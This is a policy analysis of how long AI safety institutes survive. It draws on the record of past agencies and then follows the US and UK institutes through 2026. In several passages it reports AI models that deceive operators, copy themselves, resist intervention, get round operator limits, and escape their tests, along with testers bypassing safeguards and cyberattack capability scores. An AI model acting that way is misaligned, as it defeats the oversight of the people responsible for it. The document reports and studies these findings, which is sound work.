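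Survival also varied with the type of work. Security organisations ended more often than average, mostly during geopolitical upheavals and usually without being replaced. Technical and scientific bodies ended less often, and when they did, it was often in peacetime and a new body with a similar mandate took over. International work on AI risk has features of both, so it is hard to say which record applies. In a later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni again found that outside shocks were a leading reason organisations ended.

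An organisation can also stay open without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) sorted international economic organisations since 1950 into three groups. About 52% were alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their stated goals. About 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices and met fairly regularly but made little progress. The other 10% or so were dead, with no visible activity, even if they still existed on paper.

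The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African states, went dormant within months of its founding in the late 1980s. It held meetings until 1994, a summit in 2001 failed to revive it, and it did not meet in full again until 2012. Gray attributes whether such organisations stay active mainly to their staff. An organisation is more likely to keep working if it can attract capable officials, partly by having its headquarters somewhere they want to live, and if it lets them make decisions. This is a correlation, and good officials may also avoid organisations that are already failing.

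### Does a renamed agency count as dead?

Gray's figures give a death rate of 10% or a failure rate of 48%, depending on whether zombies count as survivors. The American figures depend just as much on definitions. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government had eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed, but not if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. Under the second condition, an agency can be "dead" while many of its staff go on doing the same work. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of Lewis's article, listed the National Biological Service among the dead, although most of its people and functions had moved to the Geological Survey.

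| Body | What happened | Ended, by Lewis's rule? | Did the original work go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 and set up no successor | Yes | No |
| National Biological Service | It lost its independence, and most of its staff went to the Geological Survey | Yes | Mostly |
| Interstate Commerce Commission | Congress abolished it in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new board | Yes | Partly |
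| Economic Community of West African States | It achieved little on trade and turned to peacekeeping in 1990 | No | Hardly |

Counting closures overstates the loss when work moves elsewhere and misses it when an organisation stays open but no longer does its original work. Carpenter and Lewis left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, arguing that such cases were rare and that deep cuts often come shortly before a formal closure. Gray's results suggest that such cases are common, at least among international bodies. Gray has since proposed, in a policy brief for the United Nations University, comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, which would reveal a decline that a list of surviving organisations would not show.

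### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Members had been fighting over projects such as a supersonic airliner, and they got most of their technical advice from the executive branch, which wanted to build those projects. The new office would study the likely effects of technologies and report directly to Congress.

The Office of Technology Assessment had most of the protections a designer could ask for, including its own statute. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw it so that neither party could easily use it against the other. By the early 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff, a wide network of outside experts and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. It published some 750 reports over its lifetime.

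In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to cut government, and decided to start with Congress's own budget. According to Carpenter and Lewis, the leadership presented closing the Office of Technology Assessment as a saving, but many Republicans also resented the office for moving into subjects, such as health care, that they thought lay outside its original remit. Some remembered its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defence. These complaints had made little difference while Democrats held the majority.

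Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, campaigned to save the OTA, and in June 1995 the House voted to keep it going on less money. The Senate voted to close it, and the final bill included money only for shutting it down. The OTA closed at the end of September. Congress has never repealed the 1972 act, so for more than thirty years the office has existed in law without any staff or money.

*The Death of an Agency* (Bimber, 1998) argues that Congress singled out the OTA because it had a tiny budget, low political visibility and no constituency. Closing the office saved almost nothing by federal standards, but the new Republican majority wanted to show that it would make sacrifices itself, and this was a way to do so without angering many voters. The same Republicans also wanted to abolish the National Endowment for the Arts, but it gave grants to theatres, museums and orchestras all over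 the country, and these fought for it. Congress cut its budget by about 40% instead.

The main users of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were congressional committees, whose chairs could request its studies. This gave it influence, but the chairs who relied on it lost their posts on the day the majority changed. Obscurity had more or less protected the OTA for two decades, including six years when Republicans controlled both the Senate and the White House. Lack of attention alone did not end it, but its obscurity became a danger once a new majority wanted something easy to cut.

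Other bodies gradually took up the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). European parliaments had copied its model while it still existed, and Britain's Parliament founded a science and technology office in 1989. In Washington, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, began a small technology assessment pilot in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That same year, House Democrats tried to restart the OTA with a modest sum, but the Senate did not agree. Congress therefore had no comparable in-house capacity for most of a quarter of a century, while the commercial internet, smartphones and social media spread.

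### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2009 President Obama called for the world to secure its vulnerable nuclear material within four years, so that terrorists could not steal enough for a bomb. A year later 47 countries sent leaders or senior representatives to a summit in Washington. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The series had no founding treaty, permanent staff or secretariat. Officials in each government prepared the next meeting, and the White House pushed them to do it.

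Leaders do not like to arrive at a summit with nothing to announce, so the organisers encouraged each country to bring a national pledge, such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium. Diplomats called this a "house gift". From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets". Countries reported their progress at the following summit, so each meeting served as a deadline for the promises made at the last one.

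According to the White House, participants made more than 260 national commitments at the first three Nuclear Security Summits and had carried out nearly three-quarters of them by 2016. It also reported that countries had removed or disposed of about 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. These figures come from the summits' sponsor, and American programmes had been removing such material for years before Obama took office, so not all of the removals were due to the summits, though the summits did speed them up. Ukraine, for example, sent away the last of its highly enriched uranium days before the Seoul summit, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

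The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. In 2005 governments had agreed to extend the convention on the protection of nuclear material, which dealt mainly with material in international transport, to material stored or used inside a country. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the convention's members, but when the summits began, only about a third of that number had ratified it. The United States did not ratify it until 2015. The amendment took effect in May 2016, five weeks after the final summit. The countries that had joined it met to review it in 2022. The amendment requires this review, so no president had to sponsor the meeting.

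Obama had planned the 2016 nuclear security summit as the last, so the series ended before Donald Trump took office. To carry on the work, the leaders adopted action plans for five existing bodies, including the United Nations, Interpol and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About forty countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, whose officials meet regularly, and the IAEA continued to hold ministerial conferences on the subject every few years.

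These arrangements have kept officials in touch but have not replaced the pressure from heads of government. Russia had already stayed away from the 2016 summit. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, one of the five bodies, was co-chaired by Russia and the United States and suspended its work after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The IAEA's 2024 conference ended without an agreed ministerial declaration. The nuclear security index published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, recorded slower improvement in 2020 and deterioration in many countries in 2023. The end of the summits explains only part of this, because the war and worsening relations between the great powers would have done damage even if the summits had continued.

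The measures that lasted best no longer needed a leader's attention. Once uranium has left a country, someone would have to make or buy more to replace it, and a ratified treaty binds the next government. The measures that depended on repeated effort faded. Most promises about AI also depend on repeated effort, since a company that agrees to have its models tested has to keep that promise with every new model.

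### What the record means for very young bodies

Given these closure rates, survival alone is weak evidence that an institution founded in 2023 has held up well. Carpenter and Lewis's 227 closures occurred over about 6,300 agency-years (one agency open for one year is one agency-year), so on average about 3.6% of open agencies closed each year. At that rate, roughly 95% of agencies would survive any given fifteen months, the length of the recent low in attention to AI risk. If a hostile president and Congress tripled the rate, about 87% still would. An AI institute that was still open in May 2026 had therefore done what most agencies do, whether or not they have a constituency. Its staff, budget and output during those months are much better evidence of how well it held up.

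The risk for such an institute may also be higher than these averages. Lewis left out research institutions, advisory commissions and offices too small for the *Government Manual*. A testing unit inside a larger agency could easily fall into one of those categories, and it can close without appearing in any dataset. If the risk is greatest between the second and fifth years, as estimated, bodies founded in late 2023 entered that period only in late 2025 and will remain in it until about 2028.

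None of these studies measured whether an institution kept up with its subject. The OTA often took a year or two over a report, which was acceptable for acid rain, but an AI institute has to keep revising its tests as models improve. Frequent change may itself be risky. Among 142 independent American agencies, those that adapted most actively were more likely to close, though not adapting gave no clear protection either. This may be because agencies already in trouble try hardest to adapt.

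Fast-moving technology could also shorten the time politicians take to learn whether an agency works. Carpenter and Lewis assumed that informative failures are rare, so a government may need years to judge an agency. Serious AI incidents now happen more often than they assumed. A testing body could prove its worth early by catching a dangerous flaw, or it could miss one in its second year, before it has a long record of success to outweigh the failure.

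## The US institute: renamed twice, expanded and then silenced

The US institute, like others founded in late 2023, is now in its riskiest years. It is tiny and, like the hypothetical testing unit, can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees. When political attention was lowest, Trump had just thrown out his predecessor's AI policy, but the institute kept testing models. Its worst trouble came in the summer of 2026, when the White House was more worried about AI than at any time since Trump returned to office.

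### An office with borrowed staff

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to let the government test their newest models before release. It then needed people to run the tests. That November, at the first AI summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

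Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025 and was about the fifth person to join. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalled that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, and that the department paid for it with "couch change", the small sums left in its budget. Stanford had lent Reich to the institute under a law that lets outside organisations pay for federal employees, and Reich counted costing the government nothing among the main qualifications for the job.

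The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House in February 2024. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, led the development of tests meant to show whether a model could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or attack computer systems. The tests also covered autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on its access to new models and the sharing of results.

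Biden's executive order required developers to report on their own safety tests, but no rule required them to submit a model for outside testing. According to Reich, they needed little persuading, because an outside test let them say they weren't grading their "own homework" and might protect them from liability if a model caused a disaster. Reich often worried that people would mistake these tests for a certificate of safety, and the staff kept repeating that they had checked only a few specific risks.

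### What the low of 2025 changed

Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office. The institute stayed open, but the new commerce secretary could keep, change or close it. Kelly and a few colleagues left. Reich said in March 2025 that most of the people who had joined under Biden were still there, and that those who had gone had left by choice. Reich knew of no company that had withdrawn from testing.

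Reich was more afraid that the institute would be damaged by accident than deliberately. The administration was dismissing probationary employees, recent hires with little job protection, across the government. The institute was barely a year old and most of its staff were recent hires, so these general cuts could have emptied it. By March that had not happened.

The institute took no part in the Paris summit in February, and its staff were expecting changes. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the office's name and left its responsibilities largely the same, including its work with other countries. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead.

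Lutnick complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he also promised that the centre would keep AI systems secure by national security standards, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie was more hopeful in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie thought the core mission was continuing under a new name and credited support from both parties, industry and the public.

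The department also gave the centre a new list of tasks, reprinted by SSTI, a non-profit that follows American science policy. An almost identical list is still on the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

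Two of the subjects Reich described, nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, are missing. Much work on nuclear weapons is classified, which may explain why an office limited to unclassified evaluations doesn't mention them. The absence of autonomous replication is more worrying, because that subject was the closest to the fear that AI could escape human control. Officials can also cite the word "demonstrable" as a reason to ignore a danger until somebody has seen it happen.

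The list also includes work that has little to do with the safety of American models. The centre assesses foreign models for back doors and "malign foreign influence", follows the international competition in AI, and resists "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This was a mild case of the conversion that Mahoney and Thelen's theory predicted for a body whose vague mandate rests on an executive decision. The centre continued its earlier testing, but with fewer named risks, and took on several new duties.

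It is hard to judge how much work the centre did in its first months under Trump. NIST's list of the institute's news includes no new technical work after January 2025 until an item that refers to Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, though the list may be incomplete. Output was steady from that autumn. The centre evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. Early in 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a guide to testing language models with standard sets of questions.

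Congress also allowed the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, well into the period of low political attention. The provision doesn't guarantee any funding, but Congress could easily have left it out if it had wanted to deprive the centre of money.

The institute kept testing while political attention was low, though its purpose changed somewhat. This is a better outcome than we would expect if institutions weaken as attention fades. Reich thought its focus on national security helped, since biological weapons and cyberattacks worry Republicans as much as Democrats. The institute also cost very little, and nobody seems to have seriously tried to close it, so its supporters never had to show whether they could save it.

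### Two directors and three new agreements

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. Axios reported that Burns was out after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder account, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork. A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

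Burns's last employer, Anthropic, is probably part of the explanation. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply chain risk. If that was the reason, the institute may have a lasting problem, because many of the people best able to judge the newest models have worked for the companies that make them, and a quarrel with one company can rule out its former staff. Meanwhile, the government needed Anthropic's technology enough that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

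The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Less than two weeks later, on 5 May, the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow it to test models before and after release and to do research with the companies. Microsoft said it would work with government scientists to "probe unexpected behaviors" and build shared data and procedures for testing. The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, so it now had agreements with five leading American developers.

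Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the agreements to alarm over Mythos's hacking abilities, but noted that the administration had promised such partnerships in July 2025. Mythos therefore probably sped up an existing plan. The centre told reporters that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could find out what a model was able to do, including things it would normally refuse.

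NIST's news list has an entry for a research agreement with OpenMined, a small non-profit, but none for the deals of 5 May. This doesn't by itself show that anyone removed an entry, but outsiders have to rely mainly on press reports to learn what the companies agreed to.

Fall resigned after about three months. A Commerce official told reporters the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. In April, however, the department had introduced Fall simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

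### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. The order's stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, from cyberattack, and it moved the review of models towards security officials.

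A week later, The Wall Street Journal described the struggle behind the order, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the account. The order was a victory for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government implemented the order. The centre could still test models and share its findings with other agencies.

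In April, the month Burns arrived and left, Lutnick had already invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. The White House had thus begun to take an interest in running the centre before the May agreements, when it still looked like a low-profile part of a standards agency.

### What the institute still publishes

The institute resumed publishing reports within about six weeks of the first news that it had stopped. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, is the fullest account of the institute's condition that autumn, but it overstates the halt when it says the institute had "stopped publishing its research".

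On 17 July the centre released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at the time of its release. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than those of the American models used for comparison. An assessment of the model's successor, GLM-5.3, followed later in the summer.

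The most revealing of these reports is the American and British institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The testers had models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached an average of 28.5 steps, and the best two finished six and seven times out of ten.

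The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and checked how far it could turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program. The strongest models, running without the safeguards used in their public versions, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Readers can therefore infer from this report on a Chinese model that American models are far more dangerous as hacking tools, but the report does not name them.

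Reports whose main subject is an American model still seem to be off limits. The centre had published very few of these even before the halt. The latest evaluation of an unreleased American model on NIST's list is a joint exercise with the British institute from late 2024. By May 2026 the centre had finished more than 40 evaluations and published only a handful. The June instruction made its usual practice of withholding results mandatory, just after it had gained access to three more companies' models.

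General guidance has continued too. In October the centre published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It recommends ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, such as getting round their operator's limits. The last practice is to share information about incidents publicly. This behaviour by agents is close to the loss of control that had disappeared from the mission list, and the guidance appeared three months after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their tests. In late November the centre asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI. The consultation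 is open until 22 February 2027.

### Were there good reasons for secrecy?

The Journal reported that the halt came amid growing concern that people would misuse the newest models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Whether or not that concern was the officials' reason, it supports a serious argument for secrecy. The institute often tests models with their safeguards reduced, so its results show what an attacker could do after getting past them. An attacker might learn from a detailed report which model to choose and which weaknesses to target. Developers may also show the testers more if they know that nothing embarrassing will be published.

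But the centre's later reports don't fit well with the argument that publishing a model's weaknesses is too dangerous. On 23 July it announced that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. By that argument, this weakness was especially dangerous to publish, because Moonshot planned to make the model free to download within days, after which nobody could have repaired the copies in circulation. The report also shows how to avoid the problem, since it gives scores without explaining how to repeat the attacks. The centre could publish a similar summary for each American model.

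Critics cited by ABC News suspect another motive. They fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the AI industry, which the administration has largely trusted to police itself. The record since June fits that suspicion, because the public hears about the failings of Chinese products but not of American ones. It also fits ordinary confidentiality, since the centre has agreements with the American companies about who sees the results, whereas anyone can test a downloadable Chinese model and write about it. OpenAI had also asked the government to strengthen the centre only days before the halt came to light. A company might want a strong tester that reports in private, but OpenAI's request is not evidence that the industry was trying to get rid of the centre.

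Rivalry inside the government explains the timing better than either account. The halt came with an order that gave Cairncross and Bessent more power, and it was to last until officials had put the order into effect. An office in another department that kept publishing its own verdicts would have been a nuisance to whoever ran the new system. This is an inference from who gained, and Cairncross may also have been sincerely worried about hackers.

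If security was the reason, the administration could have made that more credible by saying which details it wanted to withhold or by setting a date for reports to resume. Instead, Congress was asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Open-ended secrecy is convenient for officials whether or not it protects anyone, so the security argument deserves less weight the longer the secrecy lasts.

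This helps explain why access grew and publication stopped while attention was high. When attention was low, hardly anyone senior cared what the centre found, and it could publish a report on DeepSeek without upsetting a cabinet member. Mythos made the centre's findings valuable, which gave the companies more reason to cooperate and powerful officials more reason to want the results for themselves. A body with no legal protection can lose its independence when officials want its results as easily as it can lose its budget when they ignore it. The Office of Technology Assessment was also safest while few people noticed it.

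The loss matters more for this institute than it would for a regulator, because the institute can't fine a company or stop a release. If it finds a dangerous flaw and the developer does nothing, it can only warn others, and since June it has been free to warn only people inside the government. Nobody outside the government can check whether those officials act on the warning.

### A second new name and a move towards the White House

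The names of federal AI bodies were a poor guide to events throughout 2026. At the end of May, just as the White House was getting worried about dangerous models, NIST took the word "safety" out of its AI Safety Consortium, a group that works with it on AI guidelines and standards. The National (2026) reported that the consortium's new goals included AI "innovation and adoption". By the autumn Trump preferred to call AI "super intelligence", and federal offices changed their signs. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old topic page on artificial intelligence with a new heading. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its tasks hardly changed.

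The struggle over who directs the institute mattered more. In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is one of its four leaders and also coordinates AI policy across the government. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so a later president could drop it as easily as Trump created it.

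Its job is to carry out the voluntary accord that six developers reached with the White House. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not explained how it will check that they keep their promises. CAISSI would be the obvious body to do the checking. But *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards. That organisation would take over part of NIST's core work.

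News emerged on 12 October of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported the official explanation that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. By November, former officials were saying that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

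The move has some merit, because the president's advisers are more likely to listen to a tester they know personally when a model looks dangerous. Some people also hoped that the centre would get more money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists spoke for those who want nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. But an informal arrangement has no written terms that those experts could ask anyone to respect, so they have very little to rely on if a finding is unwelcome.

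The table applies the six indicators at three dates.

| Indicator | End of 2024 | April 2026, late in the low | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision | Executive decision |
| Budget | Spare money from the department, some staff on loan | Up to $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Staff and leadership | Small team with a director | One director out after four days, another just starting | No permanent director, and a plan to move three senior officials |
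| Mandate | Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous replication | Fewer named risks, with foreign models and trade interests added | The same list, plus guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions |
| Published output | A joint test of an unreleased American model, draft guidance | Reports on Chinese models, draft guidance | Reports on Chinese models, guidance, and an order against publishing reviews |
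| Use by decision-makers | Agreements with two developers | Agreements with two developers, some help with federal purchasing | Agreements with five developers, close interest from the White House |

None of the five outcomes fits the last column on its own. More developers cooperate with the institute than ever, so it is stronger in access, which testers usually care about most. But it has lost much of its leadership, and its budget, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, did not grow with its access. That $10 million a year has to cover testing the new models that five companies release every few months, as well as the reports on Chinese models and the guidance.

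### The bill to put the institute into law

Congress could repair some of this. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill that would establish the institute in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, about two weeks after news of the halt. The bill would also rename the institute again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

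The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what the institute has now. Obernolte called this insufficient for everything the centre would have to do and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, more than the British institute gets. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. An amendment to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire was also withdrawn. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more funding but feared endangering the bill's progress. He and Obernolte preferred to settle the amount later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

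Judging by older laws and agencies, wide support in Congress and a basis in statute would improve the institute's chances of lasting. But the vote was easy for members, because the bill doesn't require developers to submit models, and authorising money is easier than providing it. Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much larger draft that would both establish the institute in law and preempt many state AI laws. If the institute's future depends on that package, a proposal with almost no opposition will have to wait for agreement on preemption, which many oppose.

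A statute alone would not have prevented the events of June either, because it would have protected the centre from abolition, which has not been the main threat to it. Officials could still have told the centre to withhold its findings, unless the law required it to publish them. A fixed term for the director would have made it harder to replace Burns within days. A duty to send every evaluation to the relevant committees of Congress would have kept some outside scrutiny, even of results too sensitive for the public.

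The full House does not appear to have voted on Obernolte's bill since the committee approved it. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Funding for 2027 is also uncertain. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI among the fields in which the committee wants to support research at NIST and two other science agencies. That recommendation provides no money until both houses agree on a spending bill and the president signs it. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and five weeks later the institute's allocation was still $10 million a year.

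## The UK institute: renamed, refused legal powers and then enlarged

The British institute has no firmer legal basis than the American one. Ministers set it up without an act of Parliament, and a prime minister could close it without one. But it has had about eight times as much money, it has continued to publish, and three prime ministers in a row have kept it.

### From taskforce to institute

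In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce, which started with £100 million. Its jobs were to research the safety of advanced AI, find uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. That November ministers made the safety researchers into the AI Safety Institute. The other two jobs stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so the institute began with no direct duty to promote AI.

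In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, ministers gave its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. They expected the first tests to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or obtain biological or chemical weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy.
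- **System safety and security:** how well a developer's safeguards stand up to people who try to break them.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene, and perhaps whether it could help build more powerful AI.

The paper also said the institute would not regulate anyone, declare any model safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. Developers would give it access voluntarily.

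The institute was a directorate of DSIT, an ordinary division with no legal existence of its own. DSIT nevertheless called it permanent and promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. That condition allowed any later government to cut the funding without openly breaking the promise.

### Money and staff

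Labour inherited the promise in July 2024. The best test came in June 2025, when AI risk was low on the political agenda and the Treasury was setting departmental budgets for several years ahead. Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor, pledged £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. A year later the institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. At that rate, £240 million would last just over three and a half years.

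Few voters would have noticed if Reeves had cut the institute that summer. No scandal or scare was pressing the Treasury to fund it, and the party that had made the original promise was in opposition. The 2025 settlement is therefore better evidence of the institute's durability than anything it received in 2026.

The technical staff grew from about 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 by June 2026. The institute describes its model as a "startup in the government" and has recruited much of its leadership from companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the taskforce, was still chairing the institute in 2026.

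Normal civil service pay would not attract the researchers the institute needs. In 2025 it advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, and at the top of that range about half the money was a "technical talent allowance" rather than basic salary. This is generous for a government scientist but far below what the leading AI companies pay. The institute partly compensates with benefits that are hard to buy elsewhere, such as early access to several rival companies' models and priority use of Britain's public supercomputers. A government that wanted to weaken the institute without announcing it could freeze the allowance, which would drive researchers out.

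### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

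In his letter, Kyle ruled out work on freedom of speech, which had never been among the institute's four areas. He may have meant this for Americans who associated AI safety with censorship, though he wrote only that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

Dropping bias was a real change, because the institute's founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test. Kyle pointed out that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias, including a competition for ways to reduce it. That division of labour was reasonable in 2025, but it depended on DSIT, which no longer exists.

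Some of the change was only in emphasis. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", but open models had been in its scope since 2023. The main addition was a criminal misuse team that worked with the Home Office, giving a second large department a reason to care about the institute's future.

Kyle kept loss of control within the institute's remit. In his letter, he cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and argued that the government could not ignore the possibility of danger from "the models themselves". Ministers often include such lines to reassure critics, so the research published afterwards is a better guide to the institute's priorities. In April 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other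 computers. Most of that work must have begun before the institute was renamed, but the institute still published it afterwards.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed in December 2025, well into the period of low political attention. It combined two years of test results and covered loss of control as one of its main subjects. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though these tests were much simpler than escaping onto the real internet. Testers had also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined.

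By June 2026, three of the seven research areas listed on the AI Security Institute's website concerned models' own behaviour: alignment (how reliably models behave as intended), control (how to supervise models that may not), and autonomy (including self-copying and attempts to evade human control). The institute also still studied how AI can influence people's views, which had been part of its earlier work on society. The list did not include bias or discrimination.

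The American institute also lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025, and autonomous replication disappeared from its list of tasks, while work on that subject grew in Britain. By DSIT's own definitions, the British institute's new name described its work poorly. In 2023 the department had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers, which was a small part of the institute's work both before and after the renaming. The British institute was renamed and gave up one subject, but judging by its research, Kyle did not redirect it.

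### Two questions about legal powers

A statute can make an institution's existence more secure and also give it power over outsiders, such as the right to demand a model for testing. Members of Parliament asked about such powers in 2025 but did not secure them.

In July an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a minister, gave a written answer of four sentences that did not mention the institute (*AI Security Institute*, Clark 2025). She called AI the defining opportunity of the generation and wrote that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described its research, including work on autonomous systems, but gave the same reply about existing regulators.

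Both ministers, Clark and Lloyd, left open whether to give the institute legal powers and repeated that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, because a medical regulator already oversees hospitals. But a developer trains a general-purpose model once and sells it to everybody, and no regulator of hospitals or banks is responsible for checking whether it can also help someone make a virus. Saying "most" left out these general-purpose models, which are the ones the institute tests.

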